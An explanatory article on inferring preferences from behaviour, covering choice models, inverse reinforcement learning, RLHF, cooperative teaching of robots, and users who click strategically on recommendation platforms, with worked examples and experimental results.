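# Inferring user preferences when users act strategically or out of habit

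## What behaviour can show about preferences

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Streaming services infer preferences from skips and viewing time, robot designers from demonstrations, and the developers of chat assistants from ratings of answers. The field writes a person's preferences as a utility, which is a number for how good each option is for that person. Nobody can record a utility, so the designers of a service have to decide how to infer it from the engagement signals the service records (clicks, likes, skips, viewing time).

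Inferring preferences from behaviour goes wrong when people act strategically or automatically. Someone who knows that a system is learning may choose an action partly for its effect on what the system does later. People also act automatically, on a cue or an impulse, and then do things they would not stand by an hour later. Anyone inferring preferences from such automatic actions must decide whether the person's judgement in the moment or their judgement on reflection counts as the preference.

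### From revealed preference to choice models

The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). In the simplest version of this "revealed preference", X counts as at least as good as Y if the person picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. This gives a ranking only if the person's choices are consistent, which economists check with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who picks X when Y is available must never pick Y over X from another set that contains both.

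Sensible people can violate Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference. In one example from an encyclopedia entry, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves. The visitor likes tea as much as before, but the offer of cocaine has changed what the visitor believes about the friend. A standard argument against defining preference as choice is that choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, and economists have largely declined to adopt Samuelson's definition.

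If preference and choice are separate, an observer needs a theory of how preferences produce choices in order to infer one from the other. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Jens Ludwig and Manish Raghavan compare the task to sonar. A submarine's instruments record only how long a sound takes to return. The crew can convert that time into a distance because physics gives the speed of sound in water of a certain temperature, pressure and salinity. Without the physics, the times are useless, however many the crew collects. The paper also describes an imaginary smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. It becomes very good at predicting that the owner will eat Doritos and orders ever larger bags, although the owner had been deliberately buying small ones.

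For human choices, the part of the physics falls to a choice model, an assumption about how likely each action is given a person's preferences. The usual one is

P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the probabilities of all available actions add up to one. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose there are two actions and one is better by a single unit of utility. With β = 0 the person picks at random. With β = 2.2 the better action wins about 90% of the time, with β = 5 more than 99%, and as β grows without limit the person never errs. Inference then uses Bayes' rule: the observer starts with a probability for each candidate utility, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that utility would have acted as this one did, and rescales.

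*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the formula even to a person switching off a robot. The person could have done nothing, so pressing the button is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on. The robot can treat that choice as evidence that the rest of its plan had low utility. However, the observer must guess which options the person had in mind, and will infer the wrong utility if that guess is wrong.

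The observer must also guess β, and much early work left it at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of guessing wrong. Setting β too high caused serious errors, because the learner then treats every slip as strong evidence about what the person wants, while setting it too low did much less harm. The paper proposes giving people a known goal first, measuring β from how well they pursue it, and then inferring their unknown goals. This beat the default when the simulated person was very noisy, and a fitted β also helped with people whose errors were systematic. However, a low β only makes the learner less confident, and it cannot represent someone who reliably picks the option with the lower utility.

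### Robots, feeds and chat assistants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's observed actions to infer what reward (another word for utility) they are pursuing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Later researchers replaced the assumption of optimal behaviour with the formula above, so that a robot could learn from a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

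Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the formula to comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's judgements of its answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well on the reward model. In an early version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which they preferred. They fitted the reward model with the two-option case of the formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, and assumed that 10% of answers are random, since people make some errors however large the difference between the clips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry model "a local approximation to a complex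 feedback process" and warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility. Only differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

Recommender systems use the idea implicitly. A typical feed algorithm uses the posts a person has interacted with to predict which new ones they will interact with, and ranks the new posts by that prediction. The code may contain no explicit choice model, but the ranking serves the user only if the posts they are more likely to engage with also have higher utility for them, and that assumption is a choice model.

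Recommenders usually also need the exogeneity assumption, which says that a person's reaction to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. For example, a user would be equally likely to "like" a given video whichever algorithm recommended it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* that this assumption holds for a naive user, who picks the action that is best now and ignores what the system will learn. It fails for a strategic user, such as a Spotify listener who enjoys a "guilty pleasure" song but ignores it for fear of getting too many like it. Their experiments suggest that such listeners are common.

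Automatic behaviour causes a different problem. A person who taps on every picture of a car crash may do so under any algorithm, which satisfies the exogeneity assumption, but the taps are still poor evidence of what the person wants to see.

### A skipped song

A small calculation shows how much the choice model matters. Say that a listener likes half the songs a service plays, where liking a song means enjoying it as it plays. A naive listener skips 10% of liked songs and 90% of disliked ones, the rates that the formula gives when β times the difference in utility is about 2.2. By Bayes' rule,

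P(liked | skip) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.10

so a skip leaves a 10% chance that the listener likes the song. By the same arithmetic a full listen leaves a 90% chance.

Now suppose 40% of listeners are strategic. They skip liked songs 80% of the time, to keep the service from playing them too many similar ones, and treat disliked songs as everyone else does. The skip rate for liked songs across all listeners rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the chance that a skipped song is liked rises to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.90), or about 30%.

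Suppose instead that nobody is strategic but 40% of listeners are inattentive. The inattentive listeners have music on while they cook, and skip only 10% of songs, whether they like them or not. Disliked songs then play to the end 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42% of the time, and the probability that a listener likes a song that played to the end is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.42), or about 68%.

| Listeners | Chance of liking after a skip | Chance of liking after a full listen | Share of all songs skipped |
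|---|---|---|---|
| All naive | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 40% strategic | 30% | 86% | 64% |
| 40% inattentive | 15% | 68% | 34% |

Strategic listeners mostly make skips unreliable as a signal of preference, and inattentive listeners mostly do the same to full listens. A service could correct for either if it knew its mix of listeners, but it sees only the skip rates in the last column. A skip rate of 64% could come from the mixed audience in the second row, who like half of what they hear, or from an audience of purely naive listeners who like about a third. At 34%, a service that assumed its listeners were naive would infer that they like 70% of the songs, when the inattentive audience likes 50%. Recording another million skips would measure the 64% rate more precisely but would not help the service choose between the two explanations for it. The preference is therefore not identifiable, meaning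 that the available data and the stated assumptions cannot single it out.

Adjusting β does not solve the service's problem either. The formula always makes the better action at least as likely as the worse one, so no β of zero or more can describe a listener who skips 80% of the songs he enjoys. Describing him requires changing the utility to include the value of future recommendations as well as the pleasure of the current song.

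### Any behaviour fits any preference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version of this problem. It describes a person as a pair: a reward, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which is the decision process (biases included) that turns the reward into behaviour. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward would fit that behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose, for any reward, the planner that ignores rewards and always outputs that behaviour.

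If a listener plays jazz to the end and skips salsa, her behaviour has several possible explanations. She may like jazz and choose sensibly. She may love salsa but be perfectly anti-rational, always picking the worst available action; reversing both the reward and the planner that acts on it produces the same behaviour. She may want nothing and skip songs by reflex. Or she may be fully rational and value only doing exactly what she does.

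Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. The anti-rational explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the sensible one. Any program for a planner and a reward can produce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into the reflex pair. The program for the reflex pair is therefore never much longer than the one for the true pair. It is probably shorter, because a faithful account of a human being has to include the strength of every bias, down to why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

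Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step but don't prove it, and they label it a conjecture. The results on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could rig a language so that the true pair had the shortest program, but only if they already knew the true pair.

Tests of prediction can't distinguish the competing explanations, since they all predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post on the result, notes that no data will ever change the relative probability of two theories that agree in this way, and that either can be used for prediction. But the choice matters for a system that acts on the preferences, because it determines whether the system plays the listener jazz or salsa.

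Hardly anyone will take the anti-rational salsa lover seriously, because of what people already believe about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these beliefs do not come from behaviour alone. They call them normative assumptions, and suggest that people agree so often about what others want because they share them. The result matters more in practice when both explanations are believable, as with the 64% skip rate. Their example is a poker hand in which Alice calls with a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of tens, after Bob has been betting with great confidence. She may be going by the cards, expecting to win and wanting the money, or going by Bob's manner, expecting to lose and wanting to flatter him with a big win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same call. An onlooker could watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards,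 but would still have to assume a good deal about how she makes decisions.

The onlooker's other option is to use evidence besides the disputed behaviour. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, gave their participants known goals. Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose asking a small sample of users what they want, in a way that invites them to think about it, then learning how the answers relate to their clicks and applying that relation to the millions who weren't asked. In the song example, a service could follow each of 1,000 skips by asking whether the listener liked the song. About 100 would say yes if everyone were naive, and about 300 if 40% were strategic, provided they answered honestly.

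A survey answer is behaviour too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways to treat a stated preference, either as one more choice to explain or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. Only the second helps decide between explanations that fit the same behaviour, and a listener who suspects that the recommender uses survey answers has a reason to slant them. Every method of inferring preferences from behaviour therefore needs either an assumption about how people choose or a second kind of data, and that data helps only to the extent that there are reasons to trust it over the clicks.

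## Demonstrations by people who know a robot is learning from them

Someone who demonstrates a task to a robot usually wants the robot to learn it. This makes them a strategic but cooperative user, because they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn. But these actions can still mislead a robot whose choice model assumes the person is only trying to complete the task.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of making coffee. If a person makes a cup efficiently while a robot watches, the robot learns little. A better teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has sat on the hotplate too long. Neither action helps to make this cup, so inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people pursue their reward efficiently, can't account for them.

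### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and both players' actions. A reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) gives the reward for each state and pair of actions, where the parameter θ describes what the human wants. The game begins with a random draw of a first state and a θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

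Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program either as a separate goal. The best pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) has the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding this pair reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. The robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

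Planning of this kind is still slow, but Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It let them solve larger games, in which the human taught, the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching, and the human got more reward as a result. *AssistanceZero* (2025) moved from games with about ten possible rewards to a game with about 10^400.

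Ordinary IRL corresponds to one pair of policies in this game. The human acts as if there were no robot, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "demonstration by expert". The robot then does best by inferring θ from those actions and maximising reward for its average estimate of θ. But once the robot behaves this way, the human can sometimes do better with a different demonstration.

### Paperclips and staples

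The proof is an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A weight θ between 0 and 1 measures how much the human cares about paperclips, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot initially treats every θ as equally likely. The human first makes (0,2), (1,1) or (2,0), where each pair lists paperclips and then staples. The robot then makes (0,90), (50,50) or (90,0), and the game ends.

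A human who ignored the robot would make two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if θ is above 1/2. Making one of each, (1,1), is worth 1 whatever θ is, so this human would choose it only at θ = 1/2, where all three choices tie. A literal robot, which expects this behaviour, responds to each choice as follows.

| Human makes | Literal robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
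| (0,2) | below 1/2, on average 1/4 | (0,90) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1,1) | exactly 1/2 | (50,50) | 51 |
| (2,0) | above 1/2, on average 3/4 | (90,0) | 92θ |

The human should choose (1,1) whenever 51 is larger than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which happens when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so the human gives up 0.02 in the first round by making one of each. The robot then makes a mixed batch worth 50 instead of ninety staples worth 45.9.

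A literal robot that sees (1,1) becomes certain that θ is 1/2, when θ could be anywhere in a range covering about 11% of the possible values. The mistake does no harm in this game, because the midpoint of the range is 1/2 and a robot that understood the human's strategy would also make (50,50). But if the robot then had to choose between making 100 paperclips and 95 staples, the literal robot would make the paperclips and, being certain of θ, would have no reason to ask first. A human with θ = 0.45 would prefer the staples, which are worth about 52 to them, compared with 45 for the paperclips.

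Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task, in which a demonstrator steers a robot around a grid and the robot then acts alone from a random position. They drew 500 random reward functions and tried each with two demonstrators, an expert and a teacher. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. The teacher also visited another good area. The robot learned with an ordinary IRL method, and across all 500 reward functions it lost less reward after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's.

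They then varied β, the parameter in the choice model that sets how reliably the robot expects the demonstrator to pick the best action. Teaching worked best at a middle value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions with the same best route.

These calculations find the human's best response to a robot whose method is fixed. If both players adapt, they also have to agree on what each action means, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left that coordination problem open. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let each player learn a near-optimal policy over repeated rounds, but real people may not learn the way the human's algorithm requires.

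### How people show a task

People do behave differently when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a teacher in three steps. They first use the exponential choice model to calculate how likely someone who is just doing the task would be to take each route, for every possible reward. Bayes' rule then gives what an observer would infer from each route. Finally, the teacher picks routes with probability

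P(route) ∝ P(observer infers the true reward | route)^α

where a larger α means a teacher who sticks more closely to the clearest route. The same idea explains how people choose examples. Three random draws from a set of even numbers are as likely to give 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a teacher would show 2, 18, 202, because a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

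In their first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved across a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told everyone where the reward was. They paid one group for reaching it and the other according to how well a partner did after watching their moves. People could reach one of the goals by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also looks like heading for a different goal in the bottom right corner, so the model predicts that someone teaching a partner will go up first.

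On the trials that tested this, the teaching group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the other group. The teaching group did this even though entering the goal would have revealed it anyway. They also swerved more often on the way to the corner goal, which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal more clearly that they meant to go straight to that goal.

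The second experiment had 58 participants and gave those who were teaching more to convey. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. People in the teaching group knew that someone else would watch their route and apply what they learned on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. On average, they returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. They also visited a wider mix of safe colours, and stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available. They lost no points by doing this, because extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty.

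Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the teaching group's routes, even though its assumption was wrong for that group. The extra information in those routes outweighed the error.

### The cost of a wrong model of the demonstrator

If people teach, a robot that expects teaching could in principle learn even more. But it also risks inferring lessons that nobody intended from the behaviour of people who are not teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that they are not.

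In one example, a robot watches where a person walks to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed, given that walking on the pavement is. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either surface, while a teaching person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is not allowed, both keep to the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts at even odds and the person keeps to the pavement. A literal robot gives "grass is allowed" a probability of

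(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 1/3

A robot that assumes the person is teaching gives it zero, since a teacher would have walked on the grass. That conclusion is far too strong if the person was just walking.

We can measure the loss from this error by adding payoffs. Suppose the robot now has to get to the other side of the lawn. Crossing the grass gains 6 if grass is allowed and loses 6 if it isn't, and going round gains nothing. Asking first reduces the payoff by 1 but guarantees the right choice. After seeing the person on the grass, both robots cross. After seeing the person on the pavement, the teaching-aware robot goes round. The literal robot asks, because it still puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, which makes asking worth 1 on average.

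| Person | Robot | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching-aware | 3.00 |
| Teaching | Literal | 2.50 |
| Literal | Literal | 2.25 |
| Literal | Teaching-aware | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this ordering of the four pairings holds, allowing for ties, in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. The proof compares each pairing with the next. The teaching-aware robot is by definition the best reply to a teaching person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. A person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who acts literally, since teaching would otherwise be pointless. The literal robot is the best reply to a literal person, so replacing it with a teaching-aware one cannot help either. The result holds even if the person is an imperfect teacher.

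The theorem shows which mismatch is worse, but a designer choosing a robot also needs to know how many people teach. If a share q of people teach in the lawn example, the teaching-aware robot gains 1.5 + 1.5q on average and the literal robot gains 2.25 + 0.25q. The teaching-aware robot therefore does better only if more than 60% of people teach.

### When people try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the four pairings on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions the person had in mind. The teaching-aware robot assumed that a teacher weighs points against how much each step raises a literal robot's belief in the true reward.

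As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware robot did worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the teaching-aware robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The teaching-aware robot should have had a clear advantage with these people, as it did when Milli and Dragan replaced them with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

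The problem was therefore that real teachers did not behave like the model. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal one for only 70.0% of people in the teaching group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group in which only 70% followed the teaching model, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. That explains only part of the result, because even at 90% the teaching-aware robot would have beaten the literal one. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

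A natural remedy is to give the robot a better model of people. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which people mix literal and teaching actions. It predicted the routes far better than a purely literal or purely teaching model, but the robot that used it inferred rewards no more accurately. They point out that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring the preference behind it.

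The proof uses nine imaginary demonstrations, three by people with goal A and six by people with goal B. One of the A demonstrations and two of the B demonstrations look identical. In an accurate model, a third of each group behaves this way, so a robot that starts at even odds stays there after seeing such a demonstration. In a less accurate model, two-thirds of the B group behaves this way. The nine demonstrations together are a quarter as likely under this model, but it leads the robot to give B a probability of 2/3, which happens to be right because two of the three identical demonstrations come from people with goal B.

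This reversal depends on the robot starting at even odds when B is twice as common as A. If the robot started with the correct odds, the accurate model would also give the better inferences. The tile experiment covered all eight reward functions, so wrong starting odds probably did not cause the problem there. A model could also predict behaviour more accurately by capturing details unrelated to the reward, such as how long people wander before they finish.

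### A robot that the person cannot correct

Milli and Dragan's robots only watch recorded routes. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a robot that works alongside the person. They find a case where a literal robot leaves the person with no way to correct it.

A person and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and each player has one more to place, the person first. The person wants either a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A literal person who wants the low shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either position. If the robot's initial probability for the low shape is b, then seeing a block at the side raises it to

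b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is below 1/3, this is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Nothing the person does will produce the low shape. Assuming a more reliable person doesn't help, because the formula already describes one who never errs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling".

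A teaching-aware robot does not have this problem. It expects a person who wants the tall shape to start on top, because that move would make the goal clear even to a literal robot. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sure sign of the low shape. The person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start, and signalling takes no extra moves because both first moves were useful anyway.

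This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's theorem. If b = 0.2 and 20% of people actually want the low shape, the literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right for 80% of people whether they teach or not. The teaching-aware robot is right for everyone who teaches but for only 60% of literal people, because half of the literal people who want the tall shape start at the side. On average, the literal robot is right more often unless more than half of people teach. But it always fails people who want the low shape, whereas a person whom the teaching-aware robot misunderstands can get the tall shape on the next attempt by starting on top.

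That advantage depends on people learning how the robot interprets them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. According to the paper, earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that their behaviour stays fixed.

The block-building results are also calculations without human participants, and they assume people respond to very small differences. When b is below 1/3 and the literal robot nearly always takes its best action, a person who wants the tall shape gains almost nothing by starting on top, since the robot will build it either way. Only an extremely consistent person would then send the signal that the teaching-aware robot expects.

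### Who is teaching

The choice between the two robots depends on how many people teach, and a designer can't assume that everyone who knows the robot is learning will teach it. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

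Across five experiments, people who knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals in a game changed those answers to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training. The change persisted when they played again, even though the researchers had told them that their answers would no longer train anything. A robot could therefore be wrong to take people's answers literally even after they have stopped trying to teach, because the teaching has become a habit.

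People may change their behavior out of intuition rather than through the calculated teaching that the models describe. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, told some participants that their answers would train an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make later. Those participants could earn more by accepting unfair offers, which paid immediately and would train the AI to accept such offers in the later session. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied on intuition about fairness. A robot that treated each rejection as a deliberate lesson would probably overestimate how much the participants had deliberated.

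*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) then examined what people do when they can consent to the training. Most agreed, but most chose not to read how the AI would use their answers. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. Because people chose whether to read it, the readers may already have differed from the others. Either way, the data mixes two kinds of behaviour, and a record of who consented would not be enough to separate them.

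## A music player experiment and the game it tests

The robots in the previous section share the person's reward, but a recommendation platform has its own payoff, which may grow with every click, including clicks the user regrets. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user who knows how such a platform learns and chooses their clicks accordingly. A later lab experiment with a music player tested whether people behave this way.

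### A repeated game

In the game, a user and a platform repeat the same round indefinitely. The platform makes a proposition Z, such as a recommended video. The user responds with a behaviour B, such as clicking on it or ignoring it. The user then receives a payoff U(Z, B) and the platform receives V(Z, B).

The platform has a fixed list of user models, each giving the probability of every behaviour in response to every proposition. It assigns each model an initial probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each response. Its algorithm uses the current probabilities to choose the next proposition. The platform commits to the algorithm and the list before play begins. The user, who knows both, then picks a strategy q, which gives the probability of each behaviour in response to each proposition.

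A naive user maximises U(Z, B) in every round, whatever the algorithm. A strategic user works out which model the platform would eventually settle on for each possible q. They then choose the q with the highest average, over the propositions that the platform would end up making, of

U(Z, B) − λ × (distance between q and the naive strategy)

where λ is the effort of departing from naive behaviour. If the platform might settle on any of several models, the user plans for the worst one. Early rounds don't count, because Cen and colleagues think that users care about how a platform uses their data and pay little attention to when. A platform in this game therefore can't stop strategic behaviour by waiting a while before it uses new data.

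### Ignoring comedies to get more horror films

In the paper's main example, a platform offers horror films and comedies and earns 1 for every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they enjoy, loses 1 by clicking on one they don't, and gets nothing by ignoring a film. The platform has three user models: a horror fan who clicks on most horror films and no comedies, a comedy fan who does the reverse, and someone who clicks on most films of both kinds. It recommends films in proportion to how likely the user is to click on them, apart from a small share of random recommendations.

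Suppose there are ten horror films and ten comedies, the user enjoys eight of the horror films and five of the comedies, and one recommendation in ten is random. A single click on a comedy rules out the horror-fan model, because that model gives such a click zero probability. If the user is naive and clicks on all 13 films they enjoy, the platform concludes that they click on anything. It then shows all 20 films equally often, and the user clicks on 65% of its recommendations.

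A strategic user ignores every comedy, including the five they would enjoy. The platform settles on the horror-fan model and shows horror films 95% of the time, so the user clicks on 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of recommendations. The user misses a few good comedies that the platform shows at random, but gets a better feed overall.

The platform also gains, because its clicks rise from 65% to 76%. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never lowers the platform's payoff in this example, because the user strategises only to get more films worth clicking on. The same holds in the general game whenever the two payoffs are identical, and in some cases where they only partly agree. But these results assume that the platform does not change its algorithm.

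### When the platform changes something

Suppose the platform considers a new algorithm that gives films flagged as toxic a tenth of their usual weight. The flagged films are all ten horror films and the five comedies that this user dislikes. The platform wants to know how the change would affect the click rate. Its model of the user, a horror fan who clicks on 80% of horror films and no comedies, predicts the current rate perfectly. Under the new algorithm, such a fan would still get horror films about 78% of the time, so the platform forecasts that the click rate will fall from 76% to 62%.

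In fact, the user would switch tactics and click only on comedies. The platform would settle on the comedy-fan model, the five unflagged comedies would fill most of the feed, and clicks would rise to 90%. The platform's data contained no sign of this change because the user had been hiding their interest in comedies.

The flags here are conveniently placed, but Cen, Ilyas and Mądry also prove a general version. Under some technical conditions, for any algorithm there is an almost identical one, and a possible strategic user, for whom the forecast is roughly as wrong as it could be. This holds even if the platform's list of models includes a close match for every possible behaviour, because a strategic user's best tactic can change abruptly when the algorithm changes slightly. With naive users, the forecast error shrinks towards zero as the list gets finer. The proof does not establish how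 many real users resemble these strategic ones.

A longer list of models can also lower the platform's payoff. The horror tactic works because the platform misreads it in a way that suits the user. Suppose the platform adds a fourth model that matches "clicks on some horror films and nothing else" more closely but leads to a feed the user likes less. The platform will now choose that model, so the old tactic stops working and the user has to find another, which may produce fewer clicks. A naive user would not change their behaviour in response, and the paper assumes that extra models never hurt a platform when behaviour stays the same.

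### Trustworthy algorithms

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry conclude that a platform that wants to reuse its data should give people no reason to strategise. They call a platform κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

1. The user does at least as well in the long run by behaving naively as by behaving strategically.
2. The naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ.

The film platform fails the first condition, because hiding an interest in comedies raises the user's payoff from 0.65 to 0.76. If the platform learned about each film separately, a naive user would enjoy every recommendation except some of the random ones. Their payoff would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.965, no tactic could improve on it, and the platform would be κ-trustworthy for any κ up to 0.965. However, a platform usually can't tell in advance whether a longer list of models will include the user's naive behaviour, and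 adding models that don't include it can backfire, as described above.

The second condition is needed because a useless platform can easily meet the first. For example, a platform that recommends only videos that everyone dislikes is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, because the best response is always to ignore the video.

A user may distrust a platform because its models don't fit them, because it overreacts to single clicks, or because it doesn't know what they need today, such as when someone who usually buys everyday clothes is shopping for a wedding. The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to offer several algorithms, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds, so that a person in a different mood can switch feeds instead of distorting their clicks. The second is to give users an easy way to report that the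 feed is wrong, which also shows the platform where its models fail. Both are meant to reduce the gain from strategising until it is no longer worth the effort.

The paper contrasts this with switching to a signal that users don't know about. If users ration their likes, for instance, a platform could track how long they pause on each post. That works until they find out and start to control their scrolling too.

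The paper argues for its two remedies without testing them. A choice of feed is also behaviour that the platform can learn from, so people might choose a feed partly to influence what the platform infers. The definition also assumes that users know the algorithm, but real users have to guess. Even if a platform meets both conditions, users who don't believe it does could still click strategically.

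### The music player

The three researchers then ran an experiment with Jennifer Allen and Hannah Li in which they changed only what people believed about the algorithm. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657 of them, after excluding 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme results. Each participant spent two five-minute sessions with a music player that had buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs. The player drew songs at random from 196 hits in 16 genres, so nothing people did affected which song came next.

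At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Everyone spent the first session using the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no new information. Combining the two initial descriptions with these three conditions made six groups.

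A naive user would behave the same way in all six groups, but the participants' total number of likes and dislikes in the second session differed between groups.

| Message | Comparison group | Change in likes plus dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | No new information | +2.9 |
| Listening time matters more | No new information | −3.0 |
| You will get recommendations | Study of general tastes | +3.6 |

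People told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4, even though the songs came from the same random pool. Each average has a standard error of about 0.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A service that took ratings at face value would infer that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

The information affected whether people used the buttons at all. In the group that heard about likes, 4% rated one song or none, compared with 15% of the group that got no new information and 23% of the group that heard about listening time. The promise of recommendations mainly increased activity among people who were already using the buttons. With the promise, 17% rated more than 20 songs, compared with 6% without it.

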